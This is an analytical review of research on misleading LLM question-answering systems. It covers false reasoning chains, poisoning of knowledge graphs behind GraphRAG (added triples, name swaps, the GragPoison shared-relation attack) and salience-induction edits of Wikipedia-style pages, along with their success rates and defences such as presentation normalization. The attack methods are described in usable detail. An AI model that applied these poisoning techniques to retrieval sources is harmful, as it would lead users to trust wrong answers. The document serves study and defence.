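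| Chain | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Director: Ana Veltri | Country of birth: Korvania | Capital: Dresk |
| Leaves at hop 1 | Producer: Tom Haldrin | Country of residence: Osterland | Largest port: Quell |
| Leaves at hop 2 | Director: Ana Veltri | Country of residence: Belmara | Largest port: Sarn |
| Leaves at hop 3 | Director: Ana Veltri | Country of birth: Korvania | Largest port: Imber |

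The last false chain has no wrong bridge, since both the director and the country are correct and only the final fact differs. An N-hop question has N − 1 false chains with a wrong bridge and one without, so half of the false chains in a two-hop question have a wrong bridge.

The amount of false text also grows quickly with the number of hops. Each false step gets its own passage, and in an N-hop question the chain that leaves the true chain at hop j has N − j + 1 false steps. If no two chains share a step, the total is N(N + 1)/2 false passages, which is three for two hops, six for three and ten for four.

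Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the ten models, with an EM of 44.27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.25% and GPT-4o 39.59%. Scores were lowest on four-hop questions for every model. A selection:

| Model (EM, %) | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
| GPT-4o | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |
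| Llama-3-8B | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |

The decline may occur because four-hop questions require more steps than two-hop questions, because they come with about three times as many false passages, or both. Yun and colleagues designed the test this way on purpose, but they don't report scores by number of hops without the false chains, so the two effects can't be separated. Gemini's scores for two and three hops are almost equal, which suggests that a few extra false passages made little difference to the strongest model.

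### Separating invented facts from false chains

For two models, they did measure the effect of each change to the text. The figures are EM in percent:

| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Evidence rewritten with invented facts | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented facts plus false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |

Inventing the facts lowered Gemini's score by 8.22 points, and adding the false chains lowered it by another 3.12. Qwen's score fell by 10.19 points and then by another 5.47. For both models, inventing the facts caused most of the drop.

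The main results, however, give Gemini 44.27 on what should be the same test as the bottom row, where it scores 47.74, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The experiments used 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions from *MuSiQue*. Weighting Gemini's score for each hop count by those numbers gives 44.27, so 47.74 is the figure inconsistent with the scores by hop count.

Qwen's score is 19.30 in both places. The most likely explanation is that Gemini's bottom-row figure came from a separate run, perhaps with a different version of the model, different settings or only some of the questions. If both runs used the full set, the gap is about 84 questions, which is probably too many to be chance variation between identical runs.

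If the bottom row is 44.27 instead of 47.74, the false chains would lower Gemini's score by 6.59 points instead of 3.12, and their share of the total loss would rise from 28% to 44%. But the 50.86 above it may come from the same run as the 47.74, in which case the 6.59 compares two runs that don't match. Gemini's loss from the false chains is therefore between small and moderate, and on either figure it is smaller than the loss from the invented facts.

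Yun and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the difficulty of overriding memorized facts. But the score can fall even if memory never interferes, because a model may already know some of the original answers, and invented facts remove that advantage. In one of their examples, a model correctly named Mike Medavoy as a founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF* without seeing any text. Some items may also be faulty, since a language model did the rewriting and the paper reports no manual check of the results.

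The smaller loss needs similar caution because some of the 3.12 or 6.59 points may result from the model having more text to read. The top row of the table reports results with only the evidence and none of MuSiQue's usual distractors, and no test added harmless passages of the same length. The hockey test avoids this problem because its false passages replaced other distractors.

CRiT-QA has no human score. On the original MuSiQue questions, people reached an F1 of 78.0 while reading 20 paragraphs per question. Gemini reached 73.99 when given only the evidence, and 53.89 on CRiT-QA.

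### Misreading a passage and believing a false one

In both of the newer tests, the text contains enough information to reject the false chain. The Maple Leaf Arena passage is about playoff games, but the question is about home games. A model that answers 4,500 has misread the passage, the question, or both, and no passage supports its conclusion that the team played its home games at the Maple Leaf Arena.

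A planted link claim would have no such mismatch. Suppose a passage stated that the Maineiacs played their home games at the Cumberland County Civic Center, a real arena in Portland, Maine. The passage would fit the question exactly but contradict the true one. Careful reading would reveal the conflict, but to resolve it, the model would need a reason to trust one source over the other, or its own memory of the team.

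The losses in these tests are therefore poor estimates of how often a planted passage would succeed. A model seems more likely to accept a passage that answers the first hop outright than one that answers a slightly different question, which would make the real risk higher. But a planted passage would also openly contradict the true one, which might make the model less likely to accept it. Neither test includes such a contradiction, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

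The tests also leave out retrieval, because the experimenters supplied every passage, true and false. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, the most recent of which are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025. GPT-4's much smaller loss in the hockey test suggests that stronger models are harder to mislead with false chains.

The facts after the false bridge are invented too. GPT-4 wrote the passage that gives the figure of 4,500 seats, so no genuine text supports the wrong answer. By contrast, a search for the capacity of the arena in Portland would return a genuine page.

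## A wrong link inserted into a knowledge graph

Unlike the passages about the Maple Leaf Arena, a false link in a knowledge graph can lead to genuine facts already in the graph. The graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and the object of one triple can be the subject of another. For example, a system can go from (Cardiff, located in, Wales) to (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom), with Wales as the bridge entity.

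Some systems search a graph that already exists, such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit. They find the question's subject in the graph, retrieve the paths or nearby triples that look relevant, and pass them to a language model. Others build the graph from ordinary documents, an approach known as GraphRAG. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, describe how it works:

1. The software cuts the documents into chunks.
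2. A language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relations between them, with a short description of each.
3. The software groups closely connected entities into communities and summarizes each community.
4. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant entities, relations, summaries and chunks, and a language model answers from them.

Someone can insert a false link into a knowledge graph by adding a triple to it, or by planting or altering text that a system uses to build the graph.

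### One added edge for *Manchester by the Sea*

*RAG Safety* illustrates the danger with a question about which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The crew shot it in Massachusetts, partly in the town of Manchester-by-the-Sea, whose official name was just Manchester until 1989. Adding one edge, or link, between Manchester and England can make the system answer "United Kingdom". The path to that answer has three steps:

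| Statement | If Manchester is the town in Massachusetts | If Manchester is the city in England |
|---|---|---|
| The crew filmed in Manchester | true | false |
| Manchester is in England | false | true |
| England is part of the United Kingdom | true | true |

Neither Manchester makes the whole path true. A graph normally has a separate entry for each place, and the film's entry should link to the town. In that case the added edge is the only false statement. It makes England the bridge entity instead of Massachusetts, and the last step is a genuine fact about England. The example therefore fits the strict definition of a wrong-bridge substitution, though it is only an illustration and has no success rate attached. (If a system had merged the two places because they share a name, it could follow the same path without anyone adding an edge.)

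### What the experiments added

The attack in the study's experiments usually works differently. For each question, GPT-4 suggested five plausible wrong answers, which the experimenters matched to entities in the graph. A second model, trained on the graph, proposed sequences of relations that might lead to an answer. The attack then followed a genuine path as far as the last hop and added a false link from there to a wrong answer. For the *Arrival* question, this would leave both correct bridges, Villeneuve and Canada, in place and add the false triple (Canada, capital, London).

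The attack replaces the bridge only when it can't find enough genuine paths. It then picks a random entity from the graph and adds two triples, one from the question's subject to that entity and one from the entity to the wrong answer. This creates a wrong bridge, but the link from the bridge to the wrong answer is also planted. The random entity may also be of the wrong type. For example, a river could be listed as a film's director. The study doesn't give separate results for the two methods, so its figures show how false triples affect answers in general.

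The experimenters could add triples but not delete any, and they used only entities and relations already in the graph. They added at most 20 triples per question, to a subgraph that held about 4,200 on average. The questions came from two sets, WebQSP and CWQ, both based on Freebase, a large public graph that Google has since closed. In WebQSP, 65% of the 1,628 questions need only one hop and so have no bridge entity, as do 41% of the 3,531 questions in CWQ.

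The table gives scores before and after the attack for the four systems tested. RoG and GCR retrieve paths from the graph, while G-retriever and SubgraphRAG retrieve sets of triples.

| System | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, EM | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 → 38.1 | 45.8 → 8.9 | 54.9 → 36.5 | 47.2 → 26.7 |
| GCR | 71.1 → 63.9 | 44.3 → 34.5 | 52.3 → 46.9 | 36.8 → 31.4 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 → 46.3 | 31.9 → 25.9 | not tested | not tested |
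| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 → 50.2 | 51.3 → 27.5 | 49.7 → 41.8 | 41.6 → 32.9 |

Randomly altered triples did much less damage. The same number of them lowered RoG's F1 on WebQSP only to 67.4.

The exact-match figures exaggerate the attack's effect. About half of the WebQSP questions have several correct answers, and a system gets credit only if its whole list is right, so one extra wrong answer loses the point. The researchers conclude from RoG's drop in exact match that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. But RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of all the questions, down from 85.9%. How often a system ranked a planted answer first is a better sign that the attack misled it. RoG did so for about 43% of the questions in both sets, and the other systems for 14% to 29%.

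The study suggests that GCR held up better because a general-purpose model makes its final choice, while RoG uses a model trained on the graph. But replacing RoG's final model made little difference. F1 on WebQSP fell by 46% with RoG's own model, 39% with GPT-4 and 43% with DeepSeek-V3. GCR's advantage may therefore come from how it selects paths.

One case from the tests does contain a wrong bridge followed by a true fact. The question asks what language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. She is a former president of Chile, and RoG originally answered "Spanish". After the attack, it retrieved seven paths:

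- One made Bachelet's nationality German and continued to the German language. The first link is false and the second is true.
- Five went correctly to Chile and then to a wrong language: Italian, Portuguese, French, German or Dutch.
- One went to Chile and then to Spanish.

RoG answered "Italian, German, French, Spanish". Two of the paths ended at German, so the answer doesn't show whether the wrong bridge had any effect.

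### Swapping names in the source text

In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the documents instead of the graph. Their attack swaps names of the same type throughout the collection, such as one person for another or one city for another, and adds no new sentences. The attacker must be able to edit the entire collection, which requires much more access than planting a passage.

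In their example, the question is where the director of the film *Gaby: A True Story* was born. Luis Mandoki directed it, and the expected answer is Mexico City. The attack replaces his name with Quentin Tarantino's, and the system answers "Knoxville", where Tarantino was born.

The result doesn't quite follow from the method, though it looks like a strict substitution. Xiao and colleagues replace every mention of a swapped name, so if the directors' names were swapped, the page on Mandoki would give Mexico City as *Tarantino's* birthplace. The path would still end at the right answer unless the city's name had changed too. Swapping film titles is more likely to produce "Knoxville". If the page on *Pulp Fiction* were retitled *Gaby*, the graph would record Tarantino as the director of *Gaby*, and his own page, if unaltered, would give Knoxville as his birthplace.

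Swapping names consistently relabels the graph's entries but leaves their connections unchanged. The answers go wrong because the questions and reference answers keep the old names. The software probably also misses some mentions, such as a surname on its own, which would break connections.

The attack swaps two sets of names. The first is the most frequent 5% of names of each type, which connect many parts of the graph. The second is the names that a language model picked as necessary for the test questions. Xiao and colleagues describe the second swap as a way to cut the links through bridge entities. But they told the model to use only the wording of the question, and the *Gaby* question doesn't mention the director, Mandoki, so the model could pick the film's title but not his name.

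They tested each swap separately on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a set based on Wikipedia. One of the systems was Microsoft's GraphRAG. The other, GFM-RAG, searches its graph with a neural network trained on many other graphs. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| System and language model | Frequent names | Names chosen for the questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
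| GraphRAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 70.0 | 78.8 |
| GraphRAG, Qwen-3-32B | 74.0 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| GFM-RAG, GPT-4o-mini | 68.4 | 62.8 | 71.6 |
| GFM-RAG, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4 | 60.6 | 74.2 |
| GFM-RAG, Qwen-3-32B | 69.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 |

Swapping frequent names did more damage in every case, even though that swap does not depend on the questions. Adding the second swap raised the rate by only two to five percentage points.

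### Dead ends and wrong answers

Xiao and colleagues count a success whenever the correct answer is missing from the system's output, which covers two outcomes. In one, the path stops, for example because the graph has no birthplace for the director named in the path, and the system may then reply "I don't know". In the other, the path continues to a real place and the system gives a wrong answer, as with Knoxville. Only the second has the effect of a wrong bridge, and it is more dangerous because a user can notice a missing answer but not a false one. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often each occurred.

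The rates also include ordinary mistakes. When the experimenters added only copies of the question to the collection, GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini failed on 18.8% of the questions, and it would probably have missed most of those without any attack.

Another test measured how often a system retrieved every entity in the correct chain. The swaps reduced this from 80.3% to 4.9% for GFM-RAG and from 87.1% to 2.6% for HippoRAG 2, a third graph-based system. These figures don't show where the chains created by the swaps led. The test also appears to have checked for the original names, in which case relabelling alone would account for much of the drop.

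The attack doesn't depend on a graph either. It succeeded more often against ordinary RAG than against a graph-based system in 26 of 27 comparisons, which covered three question sets, three language models and three graph-based systems. Ordinary RAG may also make more mistakes on these questions without an attack, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the swaps.

### One false relation, several questions

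The MQuAKE audit showed that an edit made for one question can change the answers to others. Liang and colleagues designed the GragPoison attack to use this effect by planting text that targets relations several questions share.

The paper's example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The questions "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?" both depend on the relation "Stuxnet uses DLL injection", a way of running code inside another program. The attack adds the false relation "Stuxnet uses process hollowing", a different way of doing the same thing. Both questions then lead to advice about process hollowing.

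The shared relation can appear anywhere in a chain. A false director for *Arrival* would affect questions about the director's age and the capital of his native country. It would also affect a question that goes from one of the film's actors to the film and then to its director.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of about 300 questions each, covering geography, medicine, cybersecurity and general knowledge (from *MuSiQue*). When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 of the targeted questions on average. Between 75.8% and 96.4% of the answers were wrong, compared with 57.6% to 68.4% for PoisonedRAG, which plants a wrong final answer for each question separately. On 130 three-hop questions, 87.8% of the answers were wrong.

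They also recorded how often the false relation appeared in the system's reasoning. On the *MuSiQue* questions, it appeared in 91.9% of cases, and the final answer was wrong in 89.2%. The wrong bridge therefore probably caused most of the wrong answers, although a relation can appear in the reasoning without determining the answer.

A second version of the attack shows that these were not mostly dead ends. It succeeded only if the system gave a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which happened on 73.8% to 95.0% of the questions, depending on the set. But the planted text in this version also linked the false bridge to the chosen answer, so the last fact was no longer genuine.

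Random questions outside the target group kept their correct answers, but a random question is unlikely to depend on one of the altered relations, so this result doesn't show that the damage is limited to the targets. An untargeted question about Stuxnet's methods would probably get a wrong answer too.

### How closely the attacks match the definition

| Case | What is false | Facts after the false link |
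|---|---|---|
| The Manchester illustration | one edge | genuine |
| *RAG Safety*, usual method | up to 20 triples per question | none, because the false link is the last one |
| *RAG Safety*, random bridge | two triples per path, within the same limit | planted |
| Xiao and colleagues | thousands of names, wherever they occur | genuine only where the swaps left them alone |
| Liang and colleagues | one relation for several questions, plus supporting text | partly genuine, partly planted |

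Xiao and colleagues altered collections of 41,505 to 73,000 entities, so swapping the most frequent 5% affects roughly 2,100 to 3,700 names, far more than a single false statement would.

Of the attacks with measured results, GragPoison comes closest to inserting a single false link, because it replaces the bridge and leaves the existing documents alone. However, it also adds text that gives a reason for the contradiction, because Liang and colleagues found that GraphRAG can detect the inconsistency when it retrieves the true and false descriptions together. It adds further relations around the false bridge, and including three of these improved the success rate by 40% to 60%. Although some of the added facts may be true, such as that monitoring process creation can detect process hollowing, the reported rates are too high to serve as estimates for a lone false link.

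### Is a wrong link easier to find in a graph?

A graph makes some errors easy to check for. Type rules, such as one requiring a film's director to be a person, would catch many of the randomly chosen bridges in *RAG Safety*. They would not catch Tarantino or process hollowing, because those attacks replace an entity with another of the same type. "Manchester is in England" would also pass, since a town can be in England.

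Looking for duplicate relations is more promising. When an attack only adds triples, the true link stays in the graph, and a program can list every value recorded for the same subject and relation. The list would show Manchester in both Massachusetts and England, which breaks the rule that a town is in one country. In ordinary text, the two statements might be on different pages in different words, so software would have to recognize that they conflict.

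This works only for relations that should have a single value. A person can have two nationalities, and people in Chile speak several languages, so the false triples about Bachelet would not break a single-value rule. The graph also had separate relations for a country's official languages and the languages people speak there, and the attack used both. A check that compares only identical relations would miss a conflict between them. It would also find nothing if the altered text no longer contained the true link, as when every mention of a name changes. None of the three attack studies tested type rules or checks for duplicates.

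Converting text into a graph may also stop a false statement from having any effect. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *KEPo* that simple planted passages tend to form small groups of entities with few connections to the rest of the graph, and the system ranks these groups low. Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's success rate on *MuSiQue* fell from 88.4% with ordinary RAG to 57.6% with GraphRAG. But Xiao and colleagues found that on HotpotQA PoisonedRAG did better against GraphRAG than against ordinary RAG with all three language models, so the protection is unreliable. It may also be weaker when the false bridge is a well-known entity, because genuine documents already connect it to the rest of the graph.

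A bare triple lacks the surrounding prose that might make a reader doubt a false claim. Chen and colleagues note that the model reasons from the reorganized material instead of the original passage. Some systems keep part of the original text. Microsoft's GraphRAG, for example, also retrieves chunks of the source, but the false relation appears beside them in the same form as a true one.

The original wording might not have revealed the attack anyway. Xiao and colleagues tried to identify altered text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. Their detector scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liang and colleagues got 0.53 for planted text written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text written by the smaller Llama 3.1-8B.

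Rephrasing the question didn't help much either, lowering attack success rates by at most 1 percentage point for the name swaps and 2.9 points for GragPoison. The false link is in the graph, so a reworded question leads to it just as easily. Generating three answers and comparing their reasoning stopped roughly 10% of the GragPoison attacks on the geography and medical questions and had no useful effect on the cybersecurity questions. A system that follows the same false link every time gives consistent reasons for its wrong answer.

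Recording where each statement came from worked better. Liang and colleagues labelled every text with a trust score, giving planted texts 3 out of 5 and genuine ones 5 out of 5. GragPoison's success rate on *MuSiQue* fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. This is a best case, because they already knew which texts were planted when they assigned the scores.

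## True sentences rearranged so that an agent follows the wrong entity

Trust scores like those tested against GragPoison would help less if someone edited a page that readers already trust, such as a drug's Wikipedia article, without adding anything false. Zhou and colleagues' edits only rearrange, re-emphasize or add true sentences. They call this salience induction, where salience means how prominent something is in a text.

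### Pradaxa and warfarin

The main example is a question about which reversal agent counteracts the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner. A reversal agent is a substance that stops a drug's effect. Pradaxa's active ingredient is dabigatran, and idarucizumab reverses it. Vitamin K reverses warfarin, a different blood thinner.

| Hop | Original page | Edited page |
|---|---|---|
| What is the active ingredient of Pradaxa? | dabigatran | warfarin |
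| What reverses it? | idarucizumab | vitamin K |

The edited page mentions Pradaxa and warfarin together in a true sentence but never states that Pradaxa contains warfarin. It gives the fact about warfarin and vitamin K more prominence than the facts about dabigatran. The correct answer still appears lower down, along with the statement that vitamin K does not affect dabigatran, so an agent that answers "vitamin K" has ignored a sentence that rules its answer out.

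Warfarin is the wrong bridge entity, but it is the right type of entity, and the fact about vitamin K is true of it. The example meets the strict definition of a wrong-bridge substitution except that nobody has written a false link claim. It is only an illustration, so it has no success rate.

### Position, formatting, tone and nearby wording

Zhou and colleagues sort the cues into four families: position (where a fact appears on the page), formatting (such as headings, bold type and tables), tone (the certainty or doubt a sentence expresses) and nearby wording. Nearby wording can make another entity look relevant by mentioning it close to the subject of the question.

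These cues are useful on an ordinary page because writers usually put the main facts first and flag the doubtful ones. A model that favours prominent facts will usually be right on such a page, but the edits make prominence misleading.

Removing the nearby wording had the largest effect, lowering the share of questions on which the agent went wrong by 25.0 percentage points. Removing the formatting changes lowered it by 15.2 points, and not moving the wrong entity's facts up the page lowered it by 12.5. This complicates the idea that the attack changes only how a page presents its facts, because the nearby wording adds new sentences, which are new content even when they are true.

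A smaller test avoids that problem. On 50 questions, the experimenters changed only the order of the sentences and how certain each one sounded. The agent still chose a wrong entity on 19 questions (38%).

### Relevance plus prominence

Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's choice with a formula. Each entity *e* on the page that could fill the role gets a score:

score(*e*) = α · R(*e*) + β · S(*e*)

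R is relevance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the entity's relation to the page's subject matches the relation in the question. S is prominence, also from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set how much R and S count, and the agent picks the entity with the highest score.

The edits may change prominence but not relevance. Let ΔR be the true entity's lead in relevance and ΔS the wrong entity's lead in prominence. The choice flips when

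α · ΔR < β · ΔS

In an invented example, both weights are 1, and dabigatran has a relevance of 0.9 and warfarin 0.5, so ΔR is 0.4. On the original page, their prominences are 0.7 and 0.3, so dabigatran wins by 1.6 to 0.8. If the edits change the prominences to 0.3 and 0.8, ΔS is 0.5 and warfarin wins by 1.3 to 1.2.

Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim that language models compute such a sum. They use the formula to organize the experiments and make predictions. They never estimate the weights or score individual sentences, so the formula can't predict whether a particular page will mislead a particular model.

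In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine open models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." Internally, the models combined three signals: the pair's place in the list, the other member of the pair, and a direct pointer to the answer. Place worked well for pairs at the beginning and end of a list. But when a small Gemma model read lists of 20 groups, each with two or more members, place explained only about 20% of its behaviour for groups in the middle.

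This supports the general idea that position affects how a model connects entities. But in these lists the model uses a pair's position to find it, which is different from position making the pair look important. The test sentences also had no headings, bold type or expressions of doubt, so they provide little evidence about the other cues.

### How the risk grows with the number of hops

Suppose the agent picks a wrong entity at hop *i* with probability p_i. It then picks the right one with probability 1 − p_i. If the hops are independent, the chance that every choice in a chain of k hops is right is the product of those values, (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k). The chance of at least one wrong choice is whatever remains:

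P(chain goes wrong) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

With three hops and a 30% chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 = 0.657, or about 66%.

Independence means that being prone to an error at one hop doesn't change the agent's chance of an error at another. That may not hold, since the same model reads every page. If the agent would fail at all three hops on some questions and at none on the rest, the figure would stay at 30%. If it would fail at no more than one hop on any question, the figure would be 90%.

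The formula holds without the assumption if each p_i is the chance of an error at that hop *given that every earlier choice was right*, because the product then follows from the rules of probability. But to measure those values, an experimenter would have to follow agents along whole chains instead of testing single hops separately.

A three-hop question has only two bridge entities, because the last hop supplies the answer. If each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.7² = 51%.

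Zhou and colleagues could not test whether longer chains fail more often, because all their questions have three hops. The formula also does not include recovery, in which an agent detects a mistake and goes back.

### The questions and the agents

The benchmark, SalientWiki-MH, contains 524 questions, 234 about finance and 290 about medicine. Zhou and colleagues began with 6,002 chains of facts from Wikidata and kept 397 in which the Wikipedia page for each hop mentioned the next entity. A language model then wrote questions that named neither the bridge entities nor the answer. The team kept a question if at least two of three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reached the expected answer by the intended route.

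They set aside 144 questions for testing, half from each field. The agents had to answer from the full Wikipedia articles they retrieved, whereas HotpotQA uses short passages.

The experimenters ran five models as three types of agent. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and searching, a Reflexion agent also reviews its route before it finishes, and a tool-calling agent writes its searches as structured commands. On unedited pages, all 15 combinations followed the route and answered correctly at least 93.8% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 100% as a ReAct agent. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are well posed, but the evidence is weakened by GPT-5.1 having helped to select them.

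### What happened to GPT-5.1

The main results are for that ReAct agent:

| Outcome | Questions out of 144 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for an entity off the true chain | 120 | 83.3% | 76.4–88.5% |
| Searched for the entity the attack had chosen | 75 | 52.1% | 44.0–60.1% |
| Gave a different final answer | 91 | 63.2% | 55.1–70.6% |

The attack success rate (ASR) in this study was 83.3% when the experimenters could revise the pages for each question up to six times, watching how the agent responded. The edits changed 8.4% of the text on average, but some questions needed much larger ones, since a 10% limit cut the ASR to 47.2%.

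For this measure, the experimenters stopped the run at the first search off the chain, so an agent that looked up warfarin only to rule it out would count the same as one that mistook it for Pradaxa's ingredient. The changed answers are better evidence of a real mistake, but Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the 91 were true facts about the wrong entity. The study therefore shows that agents leave the true chain, but not how often genuine pages then support a wrong answer.

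The edits also sometimes broke the rule against false claims. Software checked whether a trusted source supported each added sentence. At the setting used for the main results, the edits preserved the facts 97% of the time. At the strictest setting they always did, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 61.1%, which is the better estimate for edits that are strictly true.

The experiments had no control in which agents read pages with the same amount of harmless editing, so some of the wrong searches might have happened with any edits of that size. One of the defence tests gives a rough idea of this effect, because GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% when a language model paraphrased the unedited pages. Harmless rewriting can therefore cause some failures, but probably far fewer than the attack did.

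### Ordinary retrieval

Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack with BGE-m3, a retriever that compares vectors, instead of the title matching in their main test.

| Pages returned per search | Edited pages still returned | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 81.9% |

Editing a page hardly affected whether the retriever found it, probably because most of its words stayed the same. Losing about 6% of the edited pages would lower the ASR only from 83.3% to about 78%, but in the first row it fell to 68.1%. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the rest of the drop.

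Retrieving more pages per search did not protect the agent, but the collection held only the benchmark's supporting pages. In a larger collection, other pages about Pradaxa would compete with the edited page, and some would state the drug's active ingredient clearly.

### The same pages given to other agents

The experimenters then gave the pages edited for GPT-5.1, unchanged, to the other 14 combinations. The table gives the ASR in percent, counting only questions that each agent answered correctly, by the intended route, on the original pages.

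| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Tool-calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.5 | 58.7 | 68.3 |

The ASR fell by more than 20 points when GPT-5.1 ran as a different type of agent, so a good part of the 83.3% came from fitting the edits to one exact setup. The remaining ASRs, from 48% to 68%, better indicate what would happen if someone edited a page without being able to test it on the system that later reads it. They also show that the weakness is not limited to one company's model.

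Zhou and colleagues conclude that the type of agent makes no consistent difference, and that Reflexion's review doesn't help because the agent rereads the same slanted pages. Their setup can't support the second conclusion, because the agent reviewed its route only if it had stayed on the true chain the first time, so it never had a wrong bridge to correct.

### Entities with a similar role

The formula predicts that a wrong entity will be easier to promote when its relation to the page's subject resembles the one in the question, because ΔR is then small. An owner of a company is easier to mistake for its parent company than a supplier is. Zhou and colleagues divided the test questions into three equal groups to check this:

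| Role of the wrong entity | Wrong searches | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the true entity's | 46 of 48 | 95.8% |
| Related | 41 of 48 | 85.4% |
| Distant | 33 of 48 | 68.8% |

The 27-point gap between the first and last groups is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the formula, but it would also fit almost any other explanation in which models confuse similar things.

A smaller test on 50 further questions found a difference in the same direction. The agent chose wrongly in 13 of 25 cases with similar roles and 6 of 25 with less similar ones. Zhou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 from Fisher's exact test, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided version on these counts gives about 0.08, so the difference could well be due to chance.

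### Which checks helped

Zhou and colleagues tried several defences on the GPT-5.1 ReAct agent. The last column shows the downside of each one on unedited pages.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy on unedited pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 82.6% | 100% |
| Groundedness check | 83.0% | 100% |
| Repeated sampling | 75.7% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrasing each page | 50.7% | 88.9% |
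| Summarizing each page | 39.6% | 77.8% |
| Normalizing presentation | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Normalizing presentation, attacker knows the method | 23.6% | 94.4% |

The filter failed because the pages contain no instructions. The groundedness check also failed. GPT-5.1 gave each retrieved page a severity score, and the system discarded pages with high scores. A groundedness check usually tests whether the claims in the final answer have support. Nobody ran that test here, although it could also pass an answer made of true statements about warfarin. The reported 83.0% is slightly odd because it equals 119.5 of the 144 questions. It may be an average of two runs or a misprint.

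In the repeated-sampling test, the agent answered each question three times, with some randomness, and the attack counted as successful if at least two answers were wrong. Of the 120 original errors, 109 remained. Most would have disappeared if they had been random, so the edited page consistently misleads the agent.

Normalizing the presentation of pages removed most of the errors. A program breaks each page into sentences, shuffles them and strips the formatting. It then deletes words such as "definitively" and "reportedly" and weakens phrases that give one entity a leading role, so that "the primary subsidiary" becomes "a subsidiary". The agent reads the result instead of the original page. The program uses no language model and takes less than 50 milliseconds per page.

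With these changes, wrong searches fell from 120 to 22. The defence didn't correct any facts or add any evidence, so this drop is the study's best evidence about the cause. In most cases, the page contained enough facts for GPT-5.1 to find the right entity, but the way it presented them led to the wrong search.

The evidence is less clear on which feature of the presentation was responsible. Leaving out the step that weakens role phrases raised the ASR from 15.3% to 36.1%, the largest effect of any step. Leaving out the shuffling had the next largest effect, raising the ASR to 27.8%. But weakening role phrases also changes what the page states, since "primary subsidiary" and "subsidiary" don't mean quite the same thing. The results suggest that wording and arrangement both contributed, with wording probably mattering more.

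The 5.6-point drop means that the agent failed on 8 of the 144 questions when it read normalized versions of unedited pages. The drop could be larger elsewhere. Deleting "reportedly" from a genuine rumour turns it into a plain statement, and shuffling a page can separate "it" from the thing the word refers to. The lists of phrases also cover only finance and medicine. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to extend them to a new field.

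The same team designed the attack and the defence around the same four families of cue, which favours the defence. The 23.6% in the last row comes from a fairer test, because that attacker knew the program and could look for phrases missing from its lists.

### The AXA question

The one case that Zhou and colleagues show in detail has a serious problem. The question is which country's primary market is associated with the stock exchange where the French insurer AXA lists its shares. They give the correct chain as AXA to the New York Stock Exchange to the United States. After the edits, the agent chose Euronext Paris and answered "France", which they count as a successful attack.

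But the original page names both exchanges. Even if the page were accurate, "France" would be as good an answer as "United States".

The page is also out of date. AXA (2026) states in a March press release that its ordinary share trades on Euronext Paris. According to AXA's *Listings and market indices*, only depositary receipts (certificates representing AXA's shares) traded in New York, from June 1996 to 25 March 2010. They have since traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges. AXA (2010) announced the withdrawal from New York in March. Paris was already AXA's primary market and handled more than 95% of worldwide trading in its shares, according to Insurance Times' *95% of trading is in Paris so US listing will be withdrawn*.

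"France" is therefore the right answer, and the edits moved the agent from a wrong answer to a correct one.

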